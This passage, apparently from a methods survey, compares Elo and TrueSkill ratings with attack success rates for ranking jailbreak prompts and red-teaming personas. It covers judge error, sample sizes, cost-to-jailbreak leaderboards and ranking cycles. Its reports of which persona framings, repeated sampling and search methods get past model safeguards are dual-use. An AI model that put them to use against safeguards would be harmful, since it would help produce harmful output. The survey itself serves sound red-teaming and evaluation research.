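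A simulation in *RoboPhD* (2026), a system that evolves software agents, measured the benefit of carrying results over from one round to the next. It divided a fixed budget of 600 evaluations into rounds of different sizes. With small rounds, Elo ranked the best agent first in only 43.7% of trials, though this beat the 33.3% baseline of judging each round separately. Larger rounds always ranked the agents more accurately. Small rounds make sense in a search because they allow more generations of candidates within the same budget, but a researcher who only wants an accurate order has no such reason to use them.

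### Choosing the next match

Supporters of TrueSkill value σ mainly because it helps them choose the most informative next test. *UI-Bench* (2025), in which experts compare apps built by AI tools, scores every pair of tools and runs the highest-scoring pair. The score rises with the sum of the two σ values and with TrueSkill's match quality, and is also higher for tools that have appeared less often and opponents that have rarely met. Including the σ values counteracts match quality's bias towards pairs whose ratings are already certain.

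There is little evidence that clever scheduling of matches helps. *PrefPO* (2026), a method for improving prompts through comparisons, found that always comparing the two prompts with the highest Elo ratings had no noticeable advantage over choosing prompts at random. But Elo has no σ to measure uncertainty, and the rule favoured prompts that had already done well, so the result is stronger evidence against using ratings to prioritise the leading prompts than against using uncertainty to explore.

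### When the target keeps changing

Some red-teaming systems train the target while they attack it, which makes success rates hard to compare over time. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trained attackers and defenders against each other, then tested versions from different stages in every combination. Against the original defender, an early attacker succeeded in 55.81% of attempts and the final attacker in 92.59%. Against the final defender, the final attacker succeeded in only 49.82%, so comparing that figure with the early attacker's 55.81% would wrongly suggest that the attacker had got slightly worse. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the order of the attackers held even though their success rates moved by more than 40 points.

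Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, put this argument into mathematical form. They train several attackers and several code reviewers together, and describe each attacker's result as

Rᵢ = d + εᵢ

where d depends on the task and the opponents and εᵢ is particular to the attacker. If two attackers face identical conditions, d is the same for both and disappears when one result is subtracted from the other. Suppose V is the variance of a single result and s is the share of it that comes from d. The difference between two attackers then has a variance of 2V(1 − s), against 2V if they had faced unrelated conditions. If the conditions cause 80% of the variation, matching them does the work of five times as many tests.

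Pahwa and colleagues use the subtraction as a training signal. Reviewers trained with it scored 2.3 points higher in balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe code) than reviewers whose results were compared across different conditions. For selection, the system updates Elo ratings after every round and removes the member with the lowest fitness every 50 rounds. Fitness combines a member's average Elo outcome with a bonus for being unlike the others.

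An earlier paper on the agent-evolving system, also titled *RoboPhD* (2026), makes the same case from experience. Its agents' accuracy often ranged from 60% to 80% depending on which databases were drawn for the test, but their order within any one draw stayed stable. Elo also let new agents join at any time, since each played opponents that already had ratings.

The gain in *Peer Pressure*, however, comes from the matched conditions, not from turning the results into wins or ratings. A researcher could run two attacks against the same version of the target on the same tasks and subtract their success rates. *AgentSafeEvo* did something close to this when it saved old versions and tested every combination. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker and several defenders together and still reports progress as a success rate. Shen and colleagues built an arena that also scores attackers and defenders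 with rates.

Ratings are most useful when nobody saved the old targets or when there are too many combinations to test. Even then, they connect an early attack to a late one only through the candidates that played in between. If a change in the target has made the early attack useless, its rating will not reflect that until it plays again. Pahwa and colleagues seem to recognise this limit, because they use Elo for selection but measure progress against past opponents and an outside attacker that never takes part in training.

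### A complete TrueSkill design for prompts

The clearest worked-out use of TrueSkill for prompts is *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning*, in which Zhang and colleagues train a language model on mathematics and search questions while improving its system prompts. The questions and the model change at every step, so a prompt's average score in one step can't be compared with another prompt's score in the next. A red-teamer with a changing target faces the same problem, though the prompts in this paper are not attacks.

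Their solution is the small tournaments described earlier, in which the software gives three system prompts the same ten problems. The model makes five attempts at each problem under each prompt, for 150 attempts in all. This lets the software compare the prompts on equal terms. It ranks them by average reward, then updates their ratings.

TrueSkill handles three players as two linked matches, first against second and second against third. The result of each affects the other, so the software passes estimates back and forth between them until they settle. If all three prompts started from the default rating, the scores after one tournament would be as follows, with an untested prompt for comparison:

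| Prompt | μ | σ | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 31.7 | 6.7 | 45.0 |
| Untested | 25.0 | 8.3 | 41.7 |
| Second place | 25.0 | 6.2 | 37.4 |
| Third place | 18.3 | 6.7 | 31.6 |

The second-place prompt has the smallest σ because it beat one rival and lost to another, which gives evidence about its skill from both above and below. Its μ is still 25, but it ranks below the untested prompt on μ + 2σ, the score Zhang and colleagues use for selection. At each step, the highest-scoring prompt plays two others that the software draws at random from the ten newest prompts.

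The winner of each tournament then becomes a parent. A second copy of the model, which training leaves unchanged, reads the winner's successful and failed attempts and proposes a few edits. The edited prompt inherits its parent's μ, with this increase in σ:

child's σ = √(parent's σ² + 1)

About one step in five also produces a prompt that combines the strengths of several parents. The researchers keep TrueSkill's default settings. The drift term τ is appropriate here because a prompt that helps an untrained model may not help a trained one.

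The full system scored 45.1% on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training with the same number of attempts. Three repeats averaged 44.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The gain can't be credited to the ratings, because the ablations changed who wrote the edits and whether prompts could be combined, but all of them kept TrueSkill. More direct support for the ratings comes from a chart in which prompts rated higher during training also tended to do better on the test problems.

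No published red-teaming system appears to rate its attacks with TrueSkill. *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with four models that set programming problems and four that try to solve them. A setter wins a match if the solver does worse than expected, much as an attacker wins if the target fails. The system tends to pair setters and solvers with nearly equal chances of winning, and every ten steps it replaces the bottom quarter of each group.

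Ranking candidates for removal by a cautious score, μ − kσ, can eliminate a promising newcomer simply because it has played too few matches. A red-teaming loop would probably do better to remove only candidates that have played a reasonable number.

### Are inherited ratings only guesses?

An edited prompt is a new prompt that did not win its parent's matches. Copying the parent's rating therefore introduces a guess into ratings that should be based only on match results.

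The size of the problem depends on how much σ grows. Helen, the established persona from the earlier example, has μ = 30 and σ = 1.5. If someone edited her description, the new version would start at μ = 30 and σ = 1.8. Its μ + 2σ would be 33.6 against Helen's 33.0, so the software would test it ahead of her, as intended. But if the edit had ruined the persona, its first loss to Omar, who is rated 25, would lower its rating by only 0.7 points, whereas a newcomer with the default rating would drop 5.4. The ruined version would need about a dozen straight losses to opponents like Omar before its rating fell below 25.

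A prompt might never play that many matches. Zhang and colleagues' system adds about 1.2 prompts per step and has three places in each tournament, so the average prompt plays only two or three times before ten newer ones replace it in the selection. Much of its rating must therefore come from its ancestors.

Prompts that combine several parents have a stranger problem. The software averages the parents' ratings, giving more weight to the more certain ones, and sets

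child's σ = √(1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²))

This formula is correct for combining independent measurements of one quantity, but the parents and child are all different prompts. Three parents with σ = 3 produce a child with σ = 1.7, so the rating of a child that has never played is treated as more certain than any parent's. If the parents all have μ = 30, the child's selection score is 33.5 and each parent's is 36, so the child is less likely to be tested even though it needs testing most.

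There is a good case for inheriting the parent's rating when edits are small. Zhang and colleagues allow at most two suggested changes per problem, and a prompt with a few altered lines probably does perform more like its parent than like an average newcomer. Starting it at 25 would discard that information. Small edits may matter more in attack prompts, since a slight change of wording could be enough to make the target refuse, but that justifies a larger σ rather than ignoring the parent. If Helen's edited version started with σ = 5.2, its first loss to Omar would lower its rating by 4.2 points.

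Another remedy is to test the guess immediately. In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026), every new agent first plays its parent and three randomly chosen older agents, and a judge gives three verdicts per match. This takes twelve judge calls per new agent and gives each one its own match record before it can become a parent. One version of the system also changes the ratings less when the judge reports low confidence in its verdict.

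The effect of a wrong guess depends on how the rating is used. In a search, it wastes a few tests on a poor candidate or delays a good one. *Escher-Loop* (2026), which evolves programs that improve other programs, presents its Elo ratings as a signal for allocating effort, not as proof of ability. A claim that one persona is riskier than another needs stronger evidence. To get it, the researcher can stop the search, discard every inherited rating and run a new tournament in which all the surviving candidates start with equal ratings, much as Canesse and colleagues ranked a finished collection of failures.

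## The case for measuring each prompt's success rate directly

Once a researcher has stopped the search and fixed the candidates, the target and the judge, a tournament may be unnecessary. The researcher can instead run each candidate many times and report its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful, with an interval showing its precision, ranking one candidate above another only if there is enough data to distinguish them.

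The main advantage of an ASR is that it doesn't depend on which other prompts or personas were tested. If Marco gets the forbidden advice in 40% of attempts, anyone who repeats the experiment should expect about four successes in ten. A rating of 1,577 doesn't support such a prediction, because it is relative to the rest of the pool.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried three well-known role-play templates five times on each of 100 harmful requests. Against Claude Sonnet 4, one template succeeded on 1% of the requests and the others on none, while the plain requests succeeded on 5%. Against GPT-4o, the templates all scored 0% and the plain requests 7%. A tournament between the three templates would not show that they did worse than the plain requests. Adding the plain request as a fourth player would show this, but the ratings still wouldn't show that all four nearly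 always fail.

### What pass/fail matches add

Suppose Marco succeeds in 40% of attempts and Ruth in 30%, and each match compares one independent attempt by each. Marco wins when he succeeds and Ruth fails, which happens in 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of matches. Ruth wins 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. The other 54% are draws, with both succeeding in 12% of matches and both failing in 42%. In decisive matches, Marco's odds of winning are 28 to 18, or 1.56 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of 77 Elo points.

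The two success rates give the same answer without any matches. Marco's odds of success are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 and Ruth's are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, and the ratio between them is also 1.56. For any two candidates with success rates p and q,

P(first wins) / P(second wins) = p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) = [p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)]

A candidate's Bradley–Terry strength is then just the logarithm of its odds of success, plus a constant that is the same for everyone:

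θ = ln(p/(1 − p)) + constant

Matches don't determine the constant, so a 77-point lead fits success rates of 40% versus 30%, 4% versus 2.6%, or 90% versus 85% equally well.

Counting each draw as half a win shrinks the lead to 35 points, but the resulting ranking adds nothing to ASR. If every persona meets every other equally often, ranking them by average score gives the same order as ranking them by ASR.

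Running more matches on the same attempts doesn't help either. With 100 saved attempts from each persona, an organiser could run 10,000 matches by comparing every one of Marco's with every one of Ruth's. If Marco succeeded 40 times and Ruth 30, he would win 2,800 matches and she would win 1,800. These totals follow from the two success counts, so the matches add no information, but TrueSkill's σ would still shrink with each one.

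So ratings built from independent pass/fail results add no information to the success rates. They are better mainly when the results are too scattered to give each candidate a simple rate, as in the last section.

A judge that grades severity can add information by settling some of the draws. Suppose the judge also decides the 12% of matches in which both personas succeed, and always rates the response Ruth elicits as more severe. Ruth then wins 30% of all matches to Marco's 28%, which reverses their order. Marco still succeeds more often, but Ruth does more damage when she succeeds, which a pass/fail count would miss. A researcher could also report the average severity per attempt, which keeps an absolute meaning but can hit the scoring ceiling described earlier. Both approaches depend on how well the judge grades severity.

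### How many attempts it takes

The usual formula for telling two success rates apart gives the number of attempts each candidate needs:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

Here m is the average of p and q. The value 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 40% and 30%, n is 356 attempts per prompt, or 712 in total. Arranging the attempts as matches would not reduce the total, since it would take about 359 matches of two attempts each.

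Smaller samples leave a lot of doubt about the true success rates. If Marco succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts and Ruth in 30 of 100, the 95% Wilson intervals are 31% to 50% for Marco and 22% to 40% for Ruth. Wilson intervals work better than the textbook formula when rates are close to 0% or 100%.

The interval for the difference between two personas' success rates is the one to check before ranking one above the other, because it can exclude zero even when the personas' separate intervals overlap. With the same rates and 200 attempts each, the separate intervals would still overlap, but the interval for the difference would run from 0.7 to 19.3 points.

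Smaller differences take many more attempts to detect. Telling a 40% success rate from a 35% one takes 1,471 attempts per persona. Testing fifty personas with 356 attempts each takes 17,800 attempts and gives 1,225 pairs to compare. Even if all fifty were equally effective, a 5% error rate per comparison would produce about sixty false differences, so a full ranking needs a stricter test and still more attempts.

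The attempts also have to span the cases the claim is about. If Marco asks about the same investment 356 times, the result is a precise success rate for that investment, but testing a claim about the persona requires fresh text and a range of tasks.

### Personas compared by success rate

The closest thing to a published ranking of red-teaming personas uses ASR, not matches. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds personas to RainbowPlus, an automated method that rewrites prompts to fit combinations of harm and attack style. The paper compares nine conditions. One used RainbowPlus alone, four added a single fixed persona, two added model-generated personas suited to each prompt, and two used generated personas without RainbowPlus. Each condition produced 2,000 prompts, and GPT-4o served as attacker, target and judge.

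In 2026, Deng and colleagues reported results for the same nine conditions against six targets: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. GPT-4o remained the attacker and the judge. The Elo column below applies the formula above to the rounded success rates against GPT-4o.

| Condition | ASR against GPT-4o | Equivalent Elo lead over baseline | Mean ASR, six targets |
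|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone (baseline) | 11% | 0 | 15.3% |
| + political strategist | 18% | 100 | 21.0% |
| + historical revisionist | 28% | 199 | 25.7% |
| + stay-at-home mother | 13% | 33 | 14.3% |
| + yoga instructor | 13% | 33 | 13.3% |
| + generated experts | 23% | 153 | 22.3% |
| + generated everyday users | 15% | 62 | 16.0% |
| Generated experts alone | 16% | 75 | 19.0% |
| Generated everyday users alone | 8% | −61 | 14.2% |

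The historical revisionist looks clearly more effective than the strategist against GPT-4o. If the 2,000 attempts were independent, the ten-point gap would have a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 13 points. The two-point lead of the mother and the yoga instructor over the baseline is much less certain, because its interval starts at about zero. The real intervals are probably wider, because the search builds new prompts from old ones, so one lucky prompt can lead to many other successful ones.

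Neither paper gives intervals for the success rates or reports repeated runs. The researchers fixed the random seed so that every condition started from the same prompts, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how much a second run would differ. The GPT-4o figures in the two papers match in all nine conditions, so they are almost certainly the same runs and not a replication.

The other targets provide a partial check. The revisionist beat the strategist by 5 to 10 points on four of the six targets and trailed by one point on each Gemini model. The two everyday personas beat the baseline against GPT-4o but fell below it on average across the six targets. Testing only GPT-4o would have suggested that all four fixed personas help.

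Two personas of each type are also too few to support a general claim about experts and everyday users. The expert descriptions include skills such as psychological manipulation, and Deng and colleagues suspect that stated motives and goals raise the ASR more than demographic details do. They warn against reading their results as a ranking of which identities make the best attackers. They regard a difference between personas as evidence of a defect in the target, and they ask researchers to report the personas that failed as well as those that succeeded.

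### When success rates can't be compared

The strongest criticism of ASR comes from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates patients' chances of survival in general. That probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack. Two ASRs are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and the experiments measure them accurately. They argue that published comparisons often fail one of these conditions.

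One example from Chouldechova and colleagues is a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival method, GCG. The new method collected 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while GCG got a single response. A request with only a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They say this is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

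They then reran part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, taking 49 responses at each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the temperature, because the successes were spread over more requests. Suppose two out of ten requests always succeed and the other eight never do. The success rate is then 20% for a single try and still 20% after 49 tries. If all ten requests instead succeed a fifth of the time, the single-try rate is still 20%, but nearly every request succeeds at least once in 49 tries.

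Repeating a plain request can therefore rival an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues put unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B fifty times each and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries, though with a different judge. Luo and Han likewise found that the success rate of plain requests to Vicuna, an older open model, rose from 58% with five tries to 98% with eighty. They propose giving competing attacks the same total number of queries, so that an attack with more variants gets fewer tries at each.

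The definition can also be made stricter. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a prompt as successful only if it passes all of k repeated evaluations. This favours dependable attacks, but a prompt that works nine times in ten gets the same zero as one that never works. Applied to Marco and Ruth, the three definitions give very different pictures:

| What counts as success | Marco | Ruth | Marco's Elo lead |
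|---|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 40% | 30% | 77 |
| At least one of ten attempts | 99.4% | 97.2% | 272 |
| All of five attempts | 1.0% | 0.2% | 251 |

This criticism applies to ratings too, so it isn't a reason to prefer them. The last column shows that Marco's lead more than triples when each match allows ten attempts, although the personas haven't changed. If Marco got ten attempts and Ruth only one, his lead would be more than 1,000 points. Tournaments normally give every player the same number of attempts, while comparisons between separate papers often don't. But a researcher can also keep the number equal by measuring all the success rates in one experiment.

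Even a consistent definition of success isn't enough if the requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests that one study had used to test a ban on political activities. They judged one to be a clear violation of the developer's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence about safety, as are wins in matches that use it.

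The choice of judge causes a similar problem. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating requests unaltered had a 100% success rate under a check that looked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when the language model Qwen3 graded the answers. The rate was 42% in an informal manual review. Changing the evaluation procedure also moved one family of attacks from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

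The damage is worst when the judge makes different mistakes with different candidates. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose Marco and Ruth both truly succeed 35% of the time. Marco's professional tone draws long, confident answers, so the judge recognises 90% of his successes but also counts 13% of his failures. For Ruth the figures are 80% and 3%. Their expected ASRs are then 40% and 30%, and the whole gap comes from the judge.

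Matches built from those verdicts would give Marco the same 77-point lead. Success rates do have a practical advantage here, because a researcher who has checked a sample of verdicts by hand can reverse the formula:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This correction gives 35% for both personas. It requires separate error rates for each candidate, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and attack method. An Elo rating can't be corrected directly, so the organiser would have to go back to the verdicts it was computed from.

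### Cost as an absolute scale

A success rate doesn't show how hard an attack was to find. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak". This is an attack that succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. The leaderboard ranks targets rather than candidates, but the same method could estimate the cost of finding a reliable persona.

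They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a list of known techniques. They first tried each attack on eight requests per field and kept it only if it succeeded on at least four. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again requiring a 50% success rate, and finally on the full set of 72, requiring 75%.

Screening like this largely answers the objection that direct measurement takes too many attempts. An attack with a true success rate of 10% has only a 0.5% chance of passing the first stage, while one with a rate of 80% has a 99% chance. Few attempts go to weak attacks, and the researchers can decide how to use the rest without ratings.

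The cost estimate imagines an attacker who screens candidates in random order and stops at the first one that proves reliable:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The attacker tries every candidate on eight requests and the survivors on 103. With 103 requests, an attack whose true success rate is 75%, just reaching the bar, has a 5% chance of being accepted, and one whose true rate is 85% has an 80% chance. This is far fewer than the 356 attempts per persona in the earlier example, partly because a fixed bar has no sampling error. The last term matters because ten versions of one trick are a single weakness, which is harder to find by chance than ten unrelated ones.

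In July 2026, the random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero successes aren't enough to calculate an average cost, so Timm and colleagues set a lower bound instead. They assumed that the expected number of successes in the pool was three, because the chance of finding none would then be about 5%, and got a cost of at least $14,200.

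The dollar figures still depend on definitions. The headline costs of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are the total spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For hacking alone, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts Grok's cost at $24, whereas the calculation for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak gives $206. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working in every field, but the technical report counts an attack if it works in any one field, and it lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

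Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their calculation and found that the costs changed but the order of the models did not. They accept that the figures assume an attacker with their tools, and describe them as a relative comparison, not an absolute price. A second pool of 500 attacks, chosen by an experienced red-teamer, supports that caution. It produced 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini, from half as many attempts as the first pool. Yet the two pools' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and field. The order of the weak points was far more stable than the absolute numbers, contrary to what the case for absolute scales would suggest.

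## The case that no single ranking exists

Advocates of ratings and advocates of success rates both assume that each candidate has one strength, which enough testing will reveal. Some researchers reject that assumption. If a prompt works well on one chatbot and badly on another, its rating or success rate is an average over whichever targets, harms and opponents the organiser happened to include. More matches make that average more precise, but it still depends on the organiser's selection.

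### A cycle with three prompts

Suppose prompts A, B and C each go to three chatbots, run by a bank, a pharmacy and a school. A judge compares the responses from each chatbot side by side and always puts them in this order:

| Chatbot | Most harmful response | Middle | Least harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | A | B | C |
| Pharmacy | B | C | A |
| School | C | A | B |

Prompt A beats prompt B on two of three chatbots, B beats prompt C on two, and C beats A on two. Each prompt wins half its matches, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same rating and predicts an even chance in every match. In fact, one prompt in each pair is favored two to one. If only those two prompts were compared, their ratings would differ by 120 Elo points. After 30,000 matches among all three, the ratings would still be equal and the prediction for every pair would still be wrong.

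Pass/fail matches can't produce this cycle. If two prompts succeed against a chatbot at rates p and q, the first prompt's wins minus its losses, per match, come to

p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q

If one prompt beats another only by succeeding where the other fails, its win rate minus its loss rate, averaged over several chatbots, equals the difference between the two prompts' average success rates. Averages can always be put in order, so cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A can arise only if a judge also compares how severe the responses are. Even without cycles, a ranking by average success rate can hide reversals in the order from one chatbot to the next.

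### What copies do to the ratings

Red-teaming loops breed new prompts from old ones, so their pools fill up with near-duplicates. Suppose the pool above contains extra copies of A, and every prompt meets every other equally often. With each copy of A held at 1500, the Bradley–Terry ratings become:

| Copies of A in the pool | B's rating | C's rating | C's predicted chance of beating B |
|---|---|---|---|
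| 1 | 1500 | 1500 | 50% |
| 2 | 1471 | 1529 | 58% |
| 10 | 1410 | 1590 | 74% |

C rises because it now plays most of its matches against the prompt it usually beats, and B falls because it keeps playing the prompt it usually loses to. Neither prompt has changed, and C still beats B only a third of the time.

Copies have this effect only when a single strength per entrant doesn't fit the results. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, adding ten copies of A would not change the other ratings, apart from noise. Organisers can easily check for the effect by removing most of the near-duplicates, fitting the ratings again and seeing whether the order of the rest changes.

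Duplicate targets also distort the ratings. If the organiser adds a second chatbot that behaves just like the bank's, A's rating rises to 1560 and C's falls to 1440, although A and C have each won on two chatbots.

In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) showed the effect on real data by copying questions used to rank language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the answers of 17 models, itself included, to 500 questions. The researchers then added copies of questions on which Gemini did badly. By the time they had added 250, Gemini had dropped from the top of the Elo ranking to well down the list.

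Their alternative treats evaluation as a game with three players. One player picks a question, and two others, the "king" and the "rebel", each pick a model to answer it. The king gains when the judge prefers its model, and the rebel gains when the judge prefers the rebel's, with a penalty for picking the same model as the king. The player who picks the question gains when the judge sees a clear difference between the answers. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, usually random mixtures of choices, from which no player can gain by changing alone. A model's rating is then

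rating = king's payoff from always picking that model − king's payoff at equilibrium

with the other players' strategies held fixed. The best models score zero and the rest score below it.

Such a game can have many equilibria, so Liu and colleagues needed a way to choose among them that ignores copies. Starting from an even spread over all the options favors those with more copies. With one copy of question A and ten of question B, for example, A gets a weight of 1/11 instead of 1/2. They therefore replaced the usual measure of spread with one that counts identical options as one. With this measure, Gemini stayed in first place even with 500 added copies.

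In a simplified two-player version for the three attack prompts, each player would pick each of A, B and C a third of the time. If there were ten copies of A, they would share A's third, and every prompt would still have a rating of zero, which is correct because prompts in a cycle should tie.

The method needs a verdict for every pair of models on every question, and its guarantee covers only exact copies, though Liu and colleagues found that near-copies did limited damage. Before they added any copies, the equilibrium and Elo rankings were almost the same, with a few models moving one or two places. Removing duplicates before ranking would probably achieve most of the benefit. But if 250 customers really do ask the same question, a ranking meant to reflect actual use should count it 250 times.

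The stronger argument for Liu and colleagues' method is that Elo can reduce variety when a search learns from the ratings. In a simulation, they repeatedly added whichever new model would get the highest Elo rating. The models came to specialise in the skills most common among the questions, while models chosen by equilibrium rating stayed more varied. A red-teaming loop that builds new attacks from its top-rated ones could lose variety in the same way.

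### How often the order changes in practice

The most direct evidence comes from *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which runs published attacks against a common set of targets. On GPT-5.1, methods that sample many separate attempts succeeded 50.9% of the time, and methods that use the target's replies to refine an attack succeeded 26.8% of the time. On GPT-4 the order reversed, with 45.0% for sampling and 71.5% for refinement. In Elo terms, sampling leads by roughly 180 points on GPT-5.1 and trails by roughly 195 on GPT-4. One attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target, so no single number could describe it. These gaps are too large to dismiss as noise.

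*AdversaBench* offers a small example of how a rewrite's success can depend on the kind of task. Khanak Khandelwal tried five kinds of rewrite on 45 tasks, divided equally between reasoning, following instructions and using tools. One kind averaged a reward of 1.00 on reasoning and tool use but only 0.33 on instructions. The abstract on Hugging Face instead gives 0.80–0.83 and 0.00. The paper's detailed tallies fit the Hugging Face figures but cover only 30 of the 45 tasks. They imply nine successes in 11 uses on reasoning and tools and none in five on instructions. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide, but Khandelwal picked it out as the most striking of several comparisons. The target was also deliberately weak, and the failures were mistakes such as writing too many sentences, not harmful answers.

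The kind of harm a prompt asks about may affect its score less than responses to plain requests suggest. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the rate of unsafe responses to plain requests ranged from 1.6% for violent crimes to 20.3% for sexual content. Under attack, the range across harms narrowed to between 14.8% and 22.7%. But these rates under attack are averages over many attacks, so the attacks could still rank differently from one harm to another.

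The evidence of reversals among personas is weak. In Deng and colleagues' results, the historical revisionist scored one point below the political strategist on each of the two Gemini models, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Judges can create cycles even when the target and the task stay the same. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare each pair of answers from three language models to the same everyday instruction. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4–8% of instructions produced a cycle, most often when the three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, 21–23% did. Flipping a coin for each pair would give 25%, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles therefore look mostly like noise. On more than 96% of instructions, its preference in at least one comparison depended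 on which answer came first.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions and both orders of the answers, no cycles remained among the 20 models. There was still a milder problem, because rankings based on one fixed opponent depended on which model was chosen. Many evaluations use this method, so the researchers tried each of the 20 models as the opponent, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 lists. A round robin, in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit agreed slightly better with human votes than the fixed-opponent method did, with a rank correlation of 0.964 against 0.950. Both judges are now old, and a current model would probably produce fewer cycles. The advice against relying on one opponent still applies to personas, since Ruth might do well against Marco and badly against everyone else.

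### Evidence for one scale

A much larger study found more order than these reversals suggest. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target. They used four existing attack methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each, and kept the highest success rate for each pairing. They then tried to predict that rate from the two models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models:

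gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

Here logit means the logarithm of the odds. If k and b were the same for every target, this would be a Bradley–Terry model with exam results in place of fitted strengths. Panfilov and colleagues fitted k and b separately for each target. Every k was positive, so the fitted curves rank the attackers in the same order against every target. But k ranged from 0.92 to 2.31, so the distances between attackers varied from target to target.

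The capability gap explained an average of 64% of the variation in success (on the logit scale) against a given target, ranging from 41% to 81% across targets. A single scale could probably explain more, because an exam score is only a rough measure of skill at attacking, and a success rate measured on 50 requests can easily be off by several points.

The targets' exam scores also explained 83% of the variation in the highest success rate that any attacker achieved against them, after the researchers excluded four early Llama models. Those four were much harder to attack than their scores predicted, perhaps because of unusually heavy safety training. The fit was also poor for several of the most capable targets, at 47% for both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

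This is good evidence that a much more capable model is usually a better attacker whatever the target. It is weaker evidence about how to rank prompts or personas. Panfilov and colleagues kept only the best of the four methods for each pairing before fitting the curves, which removed changes in the order of the methods. A method called TAP did best overall, but another, PAP, did better against well-defended targets. And when one model plays every persona, the capability gap is the same for Ruth as for Marco, so the formula predicts no difference between them.

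The two bodies of evidence are compatible because a single scale works well for attackers that range from very weak to very strong, but poorly for attacks that differ more in kind than in quality. Personas played by one model seem closer to the second case. Settling the question would require a test with many personas, many targets and enough attempts to separate real rank reversals from noise, and nobody has run one.

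### Alternatives to a single table

The simplest remedy is a separate ranking for each target or kind of harm. Canesse and colleagues did this when they ranked each model's failures separately. But this divides the matches among many rankings. Ranking each combination of ten targets and five kinds of harm takes 50 tables, and if the total number of matches stays the same, the uncertainty in each rating becomes about seven times as large.

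A compromise is to give each candidate a general strength and a correction for each target:

strength of candidate i on target t = θᵢ + δᵢₜ

A penalty keeps each correction δ near zero unless the results clearly support a larger one. The organiser can publish one ranking with some confidence if the corrections stay small, but if they are as large as the differences between the θ values, that ranking describes none of the targets well. LMSYS's extended Elo adds the strengths of model and prompt without this correction.

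Models with several dimensions can represent cycles. Liu and colleagues mention one called mElo, which in its simplest form gives each candidate two extra numbers, u and v:

log-odds that i beats j = θᵢ − θⱼ + (uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ)

With equal θ values and suitable u and v, this model predicts the two-to-one odds in the three-prompt cycle exactly. It still doesn't produce a top-ranked prompt, because no prompt in the cycle ranks above the other two.

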